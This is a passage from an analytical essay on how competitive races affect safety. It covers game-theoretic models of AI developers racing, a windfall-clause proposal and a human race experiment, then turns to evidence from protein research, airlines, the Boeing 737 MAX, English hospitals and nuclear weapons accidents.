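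This reasoning can fail if news that a firm has stopped takes long enough to reach its rival, because racing until disaster then becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's main example, where α is 0.5, β is 0.25, r is 0.1 and the hazard is 1 (so disaster arrives after a year on average), detection would have to take more than 15 years on average before both firms could rationally race until disaster. With faster detection both firms do stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so they stop late by a period roughly proportional to the delay.

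Doubt about the rival does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In the same example, where detection takes two years on average, both firms race to disaster if each thinks the other is less than about 9 per cent likely to be rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may stop together or race forever. Above 17 per cent, a rational firm does better to stop first unless its rival is likely to stop anyway. At 50 per cent, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4 per cent.

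These requirements look easy to meet only because racing is almost suicidal at a hazard of 1. If the hazard is 0.6, a firm will stop only if it thinks there is at least a 38 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

Better monitoring can make things worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If detection takes more than about 28 months on average, both can stop on an agreed date, because a firm that kept going to check on its rival would run too much risk while it waited. If detection takes between about seven and 28 months, checking is less risky, so both firms check and neither stops. Stopping first and waiting for the other to respond is worthwhile only if detection takes less than about seven months.

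The results also depend on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems stay dangerous, a high hazard no longer gives firms a reason to stop, since they face it either way. They stop only if further development would raise the hazard enough. Firms that already face a severe hazard have less future profit to protect, so they may go further than firms in a safer industry.

### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

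In the 2013 model, bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities can take more risk than rivals who know only their own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capability undermines restraint. These results are compatible because developers can use knowledge of their rivals differently in each model. Developers who choose only once can use it only to judge whether cutting corners would win the race, while those who choose repeatedly can make their restraint depend on what they see their rivals do. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model has a single round, likewise note that information plays a different role when states can reach agreements.

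Secrecy isn't always safer in a single round either. In their model, openness adds to the risk only when the rivals are bitter and a small lead is very likely to decide the race. They think a small lead is more likely to be decisive late in a race, or when the technology improves on an existing one, because early on nobody knows how much a given effort will achieve.

The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about mass production. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case supports the claim that ignorance makes states hurry, but ignorance can't have been the only cause of the buildup. The United States built most of its missiles after it knew it was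 ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

South Africa is the paper's example of secrecy preventing a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without testing any publicly, and no rival raced to match it. This is weak evidence that secrecy prevents races, because the superpowers, whose hostility the paper emphasises, already had far larger arsenals and little reason to race South Africa.

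The size of the gap matters, as well as who knows about it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states always know how much the other understands about a risky technology, and each chooses when to deploy it and which version to use. A state that is behind can deploy only its most advanced version, which it understands poorly. With one set of values, this carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster. If the state catches up, it can deploy a version that performs just as well but carries a 1 per cent risk, because it now knows more than that version requires.

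So a close race is safer than an unequal one if enmity is high and the state behind has a fair chance of winning with its current technology, because it would gamble rather than wait to catch up. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues don't model secrecy, but they suggest that a world without secrets could both reduce the danger and increase it. States that reached the same level could be more careful, while states that had been too far behind to compete would become capable enough to be dangerous.

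The case for disclosure is therefore strongest when it comes with a commitment to slow down. If two bitter rivals publish their capabilities near the end of a close race without such an agreement, they may only learn that they should hurry. If they have agreed to slow down, each can use the same information to check that the other is keeping its word, much as states use inspections under arms-control treaties.

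### Making restraint pay

Developers can also change their incentives. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 paper on responsible AI development identifies five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate: trusting each other to cooperate, valuing joint cooperation highly, losing little by being the only careful one, gaining little by being the only careless one, and standing to suffer if all are careless.

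In the original table, A launches whatever it expects B to do. Suppose, though, that customers shun a developer that launches alone, so that it earns 45 instead of 70. The other payoffs stay the same: 50 each if both test, 30 each if both launch, and 10 for testing alone. A now prefers to test if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will too. Changing any one payoff by 10 lowers the confidence it needs:

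| Change | Confidence A needs that B will test |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Joint testing pays 60 instead of 50 | 57% |
| Testing alone pays 20 instead of 10 | 67% |
| Launching alone pays 35 instead of 45 | 57% |
| Joint launching pays 20 instead of 30 | 67% |

Confidence is hard to create directly, but these changes reduce how much of it developers need. Customers, insurers and governments can bring about some of the changes before developers trust each other.

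Sharing the winner's gains changes several of the payoffs at once. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. They meant it to spread the benefits more fairly, which would help close the welfare gap. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to the 2013 race model and find that it can also narrow the safety gap.

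The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Losing becomes less painful, because part of the prize goes to causes that the loser values instead of to its rival. How much less painful depends on d, which measures how bad a firm considers a donated prize, from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause changes behaviour exactly as if enmity e had fallen to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

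Two firms that know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and μ = 1.5 as before, face a 52 per cent risk of disaster. If each pledges half the prize and values donated money half as much as money it keeps, effective enmity falls to two-thirds and the risk falls to 38 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.31, because the extra safety is worth more to it than the money it might have to give away. If both pledged everything, neither would mind losing, the risk would fall to zero, and each firm's expected payoff would be 0.5.

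All of this depends on the firms caring where the money goes. If they thought a donated prize was no better than a disaster (d = 1), the clause would not change effective enmity, and the firms would cut as many corners as before.

Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so a firm that refuses to sign in order to keep its own winnings also loses the clause's benefit. They find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and rarely want to leave after learning each other's capabilities. With the half-prize pledge above, the leader would want to leave only if its lead were larger than 0.75, which happens in a quarter of races. These are also the safest races, because a leader that far ahead would choose a safety level of at least 0.75 without any clause.

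The harder problem is collecting the money. A firm that wins the race to develop a transformative technology might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The clause affects behaviour during the race only if the other firms believe the winner will pay.

### Losses that the firms do not count

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm loses only its own future profits if a disaster happens. With the values used above, two firms facing a constant hazard of 0.09 would therefore race, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be 59 per cent. They would prefer racing even if they trusted each other completely, so the race is not a failure of coordination.

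Close cooperation doesn't necessarily protect outsiders either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that when firms can base their choices on everything that has happened so far, both could sometimes earn more by taking turns to push ahead above the safety threshold than by pacing. This is true of the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.15 and r at 0.3. Each firm would accept its rival's risky turn in exchange for its own, and people who own neither firm would bear the danger of both.

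When the two firms do pace at the threshold, the model leaves no risk, because it assumes that the threshold is perfectly safe. If moving at g = 0.5 instead left a hazard of 0.02 a year, the firms could remove it by slowing to 0.3. But slowing down would cost them 0.04 a year in profit growth, twice the hazard it removes, so they would refuse. The faster pace would be worth 4.55 times current annual profit to each firm, and the slower one 4.17 times.

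Now suppose that everyone else's wellbeing is worth ten times one firm's current profit each year, and that the technology doesn't increase it but a disaster would end it. At the same discount rate, that wellbeing is worth 33.3 at the slower pace and 31.3 at the faster one. Outsiders would lose about 2.1 from the faster pace, while the two firms together would gain about 0.8.

Customers may instead complain that the firms slow down too much, since the firms also ignore what customers would gain from faster progress. The more business two firms take from each other, the more each gains from the other's slowdown. If β were 0.45 instead of 0.3, joint pacing would benefit both firms even at a hazard of only 0.025. Slowing down at that hazard might be a sensible precaution, but the same agreement would also suit two firms that wanted to compete less.

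## What measurements show about competition and care

Race models rely on assumptions about how much precautions hold a competitor back and how much winning is worth, so they can't show how much care real competitors give up. This is hard to measure, because firms seldom reveal how careful they are and catastrophes are too rare to be used for comparing developers. The best evidence comes from activities that leave a record of care, such as experimental games, protein research, air travel and hospital treatment.

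### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, reports an online experiment in which pairs of strangers played companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level.

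A winner who had played unsafe in any round could lose all their points. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had played unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 30 per cent chance of losing all their points. Players who finished behind kept the small sums they had earned along the way, however often they had played unsafe.

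Before collecting data, Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. But players chose unsafe almost exactly as often at 90 per cent as at 60, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they raced.

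The payoffs may explain the first failure. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who always plays safe against a rival who does the same earns 59 points. If that player makes one unsafe move, they win by half a step, and their expected earnings rise to about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent. The first unsafe move is therefore almost equally tempting in both groups. But if both players are unsafe throughout, each can expect 27 points at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

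The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first players behaved. Players in this group took somewhat more risks than those in the other two, so players did not ignore danger completely. However, a caption in the paper reports the opposite difference.

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that, in a roughly level race, players who had just played safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had just played unsafe. When both players had played safe in the previous round, players who had fallen behind also played unsafe more often.

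These results are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. Anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance, so the results justify another experiment but don't settle the matter. The finding about falling behind is particularly fragile. It is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for each player's opening move, and among players who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were if anything more likely to do it again. The response to a rival is more believable, since people also copy each other's last move in many older experiments on cooperation. But in the registered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect shrinks from 1.9 to 1.3 times the odds and narrowly misses significance.

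Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone. People might take more or less care with a stranger's life than with their own points.

AI models are not yet a good substitute for human players in repeating the test. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the state of play, and presenting the same game differently could change their later moves.

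### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, race because the first team to publish a protein's structure gets most of the credit. Every team deposits its results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive in *Race to the Bottom*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to study whether competition lowers the quality of the work. The paper covers 20,434 structures, each the first released for its protein.

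They measured a project's potential by how many citations a scientist could have expected before starting it. They predicted this number with a statistical model, using features such as the organism the protein comes from and how many papers had already been written about the protein. The prediction is rough and accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in actual citations.

Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited the same structure by the time the first team's came out. They measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, which leaves out the months scientists may spend growing crystals. Their quality index combined three measures that don't depend on how interesting anyone finds the protein: the sharpness of the data, the fit between the proposed structure and data held back for checking, and the share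 of implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

In ordinary laboratories, scientists hurried most on the most promising projects. A protein at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10 per cent chance of being in a race, compared with 6 per cent for one at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential protein two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the middle of the ranking to the bottom quarter. The same lead scientist tended to do worse work on high-potential proteins than on others, so careless people choosing glamorous topics don't fully explain the pattern.

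Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, reduced the quality effect by only a tenth. Structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible, provide a better check. They publish papers on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to race to be first. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality of their work should have fallen just as much on important proteins.

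The quality of structural genomics groups' work fell less on high-potential proteins than that of other scientists' work. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. On that basis, they estimate that competition made scientists finish high-potential structures more than four months faster and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This may be an underestimate, because structural genomics groups also care somewhat about publishing first. These groups finished about a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper, so faster work isn't always worse. However, they spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others, while other scientists spent less time on important ones.

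A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, randomly telling some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those with a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned 3.4 per cent fewer checks. That drop may be small because people exaggerate their diligence in surveys, or because much of the time saved came from elsewhere. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed, from immunology to optics, gave similar answers.

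Later teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from scratch, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this duplication has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The low estimate covers only the 18,963 repeats they classify as full improvements, at $80,000 each, while the high estimate covers all 54,816 repeats at $160,000 each.

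The high figure is hard to accept as a cost of racing, because it includes repeats that improved nothing. Even the low figure assumes that nobody would have needed to redo these proteins without races, although better equipment would surely have prompted some of that work. Neither figure, however, includes the cost of delay to drug designers, who need sharp structures. More than a third of the ordinary laboratories' structures fell short of a common threshold for drug design. The figures also don't subtract the benefits of competition, such as harder work and earlier publication, and the paper does not claim that science would be better off with less competition.

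### Airlines, profits and accidents

Aviation shows that fierce competition and rising safety can coexist for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell by more than 97 per cent while flying became much cheaper.

Financial pressure could still do harm within this trend. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Fatal accidents were too rare to support firm conclusions, at about one every six years for the average airline, so she counted every accident that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profit margin, because a crash reduces profits. After adjusting for differences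 such as the number and length of flights, she found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, mainly among small and medium-sized carriers. This may be because airlines short of money skimp on maintenance or training, although bad management could also cause both the losses and the accidents.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. On this account, airlines are most at risk when they are close to their target, where a small saving might determine whether they meet it. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit. One study measures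 the level of profit and the other the distance from a goal, so they could both be right, but together they don't support a simple rule that poorer airlines are more dangerous.

Deregulation is a more direct test of competition. In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and routes, and new carriers entered the market. If price competition had made flying less safe, accident rates should have risen above their earlier trend. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend and found that accident rates in 1978–86 were close to it or slightly below, according to an article from the Cato Institute. The institute favours free markets, but the calculation is Rose's, and she does not treat her own results on profits as an argument for or against deregulation. The government kept its safety rules when it freed prices, so the episode is good evidence only about price competition under those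 rules.

Several institutions probably contributed to the long fall in deaths. Regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes in the United States and publishes their causes. It has been independent of the transport department since 1975. It neither writes nor enforces the safety rules, so it has no record of its own to protect. Pilots can also report near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report. Other airlines can then fix the same problem before it kills anyone.

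Crashes are also nearly impossible to hide. Rose considers accident figures much more reliable than figures for lesser incidents, partly because a conscientious airline may report more of its incidents and so look worse than a negligent one. It is hard to say how much credit each institution deserves, because they developed over the same decades as better engines, navigation and warning systems, and most of the institutions applied to every airline.

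### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off and killed all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after six minutes and killed 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

Boeing built the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a version of Airbus's best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. The MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Updating an old design was quicker than starting again, and airlines' existing pilots would need little retraining. But the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added MCAS to make it behave like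 earlier models. Boeing had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

The House committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), followed an 18-month investigation by its Democratic staff. It describes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo, in a passage quoted in The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's other main factors: faulty assumptions about the design, concealment, Boeing's influence over the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and "conflicted representation", which refers to Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to check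 the company's work on its behalf. Competition with Airbus therefore did harm partly by weakening the certification meant to catch mistakes.

The Lion Air crash also had causes unrelated to Airbus. In its 2019 report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee criticised Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and letting it rely on a single sensor. It also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and that the airline's maintenance and reporting had failed.

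We can't tell from one aircraft how often competition has such effects, especially one that people study because it crashed. Airbus faced the same competition, and no comparable fault brought down an A320neo. Boeing's haste was also unprofitable. American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the affair cost the company more than $20 billion. The prospect of such a severe penalty should have encouraged care, but it deters only managers who believe that a fault exists and may come to light.

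### When competition saved lives

English hospitals provide some of the best evidence that competition can improve quality. From 2006 the National Health Service let patients choose among several hospitals for planned treatment. Hospitals received a fixed national price for each kind of treatment, so they could compete for patients on quality but not on price.

Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few, before and after a reform meant to increase competition. The reform applied to both groups, but only the first faced much new competition. Death rates then improved more where hospitals had more rivals, patients' stays were shorter, and spending did not rise. Because the researchers compared changes over time, permanent differences between big cities and small towns can't explain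 the result.

One of their measures was deaths after heart attacks. One advantage of this measure is that ambulances take most such patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier ones. Critics replied that people having heart attacks don't choose where to go, so choice could hardly have saved them. The most plausible answer is that hospitals competing for planned operations improved their management and staffing generally, which helped emergency patients too. If so, competition reduced deaths less directly than the headline result suggests.

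An earlier reform of the same health service had the opposite effect. In the 1990s, local health authorities bought care from competing hospitals and could negotiate the price. They could see how long patients waited, but nobody published hospitals' death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage, 2008) found that where hospitals faced more competition, waiting times fell and more heart-attack patients died. Hospitals appear to have shortened waits, which buyers could see, in ways that worsened less visible parts of care.

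### What separates the cases

The two hospital reforms suggest that competition improves quality when buyers can judge quality and sellers can't compete on price instead. Boeing's customers could compare fuel and training costs before they ordered, but they couldn't inspect software that the pilots' manual didn't mention. People must also be able to judge quality before they decide whom to reward. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores, but by then the team that published first already has the credit.

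Who gets hurt also matters. A plane crash kills an airline's own customers and crew, and Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to penalise an unsafe carrier. A hasty protein structure mostly wastes other researchers' time and money, and they have less power over the team that produced it. None of these studies covers a case where most of the harm fell on outsiders, who cannot take their business elsewhere. The good results from hospitals and airlines are therefore weak evidence that competition would control a shared hazard. There, pressure to be careful would have to come from liability or regulation instead of customers.

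Finally, being first is worth much more in some of these cases than in others. An airline that cancels a flight to make a repair loses a day's fares, and a hospital gains little by operating a week before its rival. Boeing stood to lose orders for aircraft that airlines would keep for decades. In structural biology, the value of being first has changed over time. Hill and Stein describe an early custom of leaving a protein to the first team to crystallise it, so that the team could take its time over the rest of the work. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals have since promised to treat a paper that comes second by a few weeks or months as if it were first. A scientist who trusts that promise can spend another month on checks without losing much if a rival publishes first.

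## What the nuclear arms race did to safety

A scientist who publishes second loses some credit, but many officials in the nuclear arms race believed that coming second could mean losing a war or their country, so they accepted dangers that they would otherwise have refused. Some of those dangers came from a real contest, and others came from racing against rivals who were much further behind than they seemed. Part of the harm that states did to their own people had little to do with racing.

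### Racing against rivals who were far behind

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. They had good reason. In December 1938, researchers in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the process that makes such a bomb possible. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, German and American research still looked about level in late 1940.

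In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, because his advisers expected it to take three or four years and Germany needed the labour and materials for the war sooner. He made this decision while the American programme was moving from research to production. That same month Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943.

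By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't treat this as final while any definite possibility remained. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team searching Europe for German atomic research, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test, in a passage in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The last doubts ended in April 1945, when the team captured most of Germany's uranium.

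The work went on regardless, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos and later said his reason for being there had gone. By then the project's leaders had turned their attention to Japan, which they rightly suspected had not got far with a bomb. Fear of Germany therefore explains why the project began and moved so fast, but not why it continued to the end. The *Bulletin* article grants that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. It argues that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons everywhere, since Soviet spies drew on the American work. That is plausible, although physicists in several countries already knew about fission, and somebody would probably have built a bomb within a decade or two.

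The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a mistake about numbers. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to forecast how many it would deploy. Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, compare the forecasts that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

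| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The lowest figure in the main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the actual number, even though the agencies had guarded against overestimating. They all agreed in the forecast, which appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, that a force of more than 200 was unlikely.

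Six months later the Air Force raised its own forecast for mid-1963 to 700. The correction came in September 1961. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still thought there were about 50.

### Why the errors lasted

Soviet secrecy made it almost impossible to prove that missiles did not exist. An American spy plane could photograph a launch site, but photographs showing no missiles proved little until the flights had covered every place where a site might be. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because the Soviet Union protested and partly because he hoped for arms control.

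Even so, there were signs that the Soviet missile program was weaker than expected. An expert panel had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but it carried out 25. In 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large missile force would need up to half a million construction workers, but nobody had seen them.

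The Air Force answered that American intelligence must be missing the evidence. Groves had reasoned similarly about Germany. If underestimating a rival could be fatal and overestimating it only costs money, a cautious official will demand far more proof of weakness than of strength. But overestimating a nuclear rival can also be dangerous, because people who feel far behind take risks to catch up.

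Many people also gained from the error. Bird and Bird note that each armed service's estimates of Soviet programmes reflected what those programmes would mean for its share of the defence budget. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Opposition politicians used leaked estimates to attack Eisenhower.

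However, self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecasts fell between those of the services. The Army and Navy made the most accurate forecasts, but they also had budgets to protect and may have been nearly right for selfish reasons. A draft paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the overestimates to the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights, which impressed both analysts and the public. The agency was judging its own mistake, but its account explains why even the most sceptical services guessed too high.

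Satellites broke the deadlock. In August 1960, the first successful mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. Soon after, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told British and American officers that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a bluff.

Officials would be wrong to discount every alarming estimate, because intelligence can also understate a threat. An American intelligence report in 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine Asterisk. The Soviet Union tested one within months, almost four years earlier than experts had expected, according to Vince Houghton, a historian of nuclear intelligence.

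### From fear to Goldsboro

If the Air Force's forecast had been right, the Soviet Union could have counted on damaging most American bomber bases in a single salvo by mid-1961. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, wanted to keep some of them out of reach of such an attack. A 1958 Joint Chiefs of Staff paper stated that part of the force must stay "fully armed and ready" at all times, and armed B-52 bombers were soon flying in shifts around the clock.

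Aircrews kept the nuclear material in earlier bombs separate until they needed it, so a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s the bombs came fully assembled, which saved time in an attack but removed that protection. A briefing officer assured Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". The documents are in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

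Engineers faced a lasting conflict because a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. A lock that stops a rogue officer might also stop a loyal crew whose code fails to arrive. Carl Carlson, a physicist at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, wrote in a 1959 study that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He also gave the military a selfish reason for care, which was that an accident could turn the public and allied governments against nuclear weapons, or someone might mistake it for the start of a war.

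In January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Sandia's report the following month found that the break-up had triggered steps that normally required a person, and had begun arming both bombs. On one, a single switch that was still in its safe position prevented a nuclear explosion. On the other, hitting the ground turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also damaged it too badly to work.

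Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote in a 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe at Goldsboro (quoted in Connecticut Public, 2013). The switch worked as designed, so the outcome could be considered a success, but such switches were not dependable. Slides by Sandia National Laboratories list 25 that operated by accident between 1961 and 1981 because of faulty equipment or human error. The switches came in many versions, so the figure does not give the odds at Goldsboro, but it shows that relying on one of them was risky.

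The false estimates of a missile gap made the flights seem more urgent, but the flights continued long after September 1961. The Pentagon ended them only in 1968, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). By then two more B-52s had crashed, near Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, and had scattered radioactive material on allied territory. The Soviet missile force had also become large enough to justify some of the earlier fear, but the United States now had many missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack, which made it easier to end the flights.

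### Who wanted safer weapons

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, in the White House memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The Joint Chiefs had objected. Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control* (2013) that they thought no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that they put readiness first.

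The order did not cover weapons based in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the officers followed the rule but removed most of its effect.

Designs that could better survive a crash or fire took longer to introduce than locks. Sandia National Laboratories dates the first weapon with the new safety features to 1977, sixteen years after Goldsboro. The engineering was harder, but the politics also differed. Locks gave presidents more control over generals and allies, so presidents had their own reasons to insist on them, while crash resistance mainly protected people living under the bombers' flight paths.

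In the late 1960s, officials set a standard that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion across an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more should be at most one in a million per year. A Sandia review in the mid-1970s could not show that existing weapons met it. For some kinds of accident, the engineers couldn't say how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials decided that since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened, it was acceptable to do more studies and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history covering the period up to 1986 still listed all four as a concern.

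Readiness was sometimes a poor reason to delay safety improvements. In 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, complained about the cords crews used to pull safety pins out of their bombs, because he thought another arrangement would work better in an attack. At Goldsboro, those cords pulled out the pins as the aircraft broke up. A programme to remove the cords was already under way, and finishing it sooner would have served both readiness and safety.

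Where safety and readiness did conflict, the surest remedy was to relax the alert. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in September 1991, as the Cold War was ending. He gave up some readiness because he no longer expected to need it, which is good evidence that fear of the Soviet Union had limited safety.

### What a clean record can show

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, although the Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. The political scientist Scott Sagan asked in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) whether good organisation or good luck explains this record.

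Some scholars think organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, think complicated and fast-moving systems will occasionally fail in ways nobody could foresee. Sagan found a long series of close calls in the American nuclear weapons records and sided with the pessimists, even though nuclear weapons should favour the optimists, since nobody has stronger reasons for care than the people who handle them.

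In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a backup alarm intended to make bases safer nearly put nuclear weapons in the air for no reason. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, bad wiring caused the wrong alarm to sound, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

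Sagan also argues that military organisations learn badly from such events, because the people who investigate often have careers and reputations to protect. His account fits the official assurances about the new bombs in 1958 and the armed services' reluctance to give Carlson their accident data.

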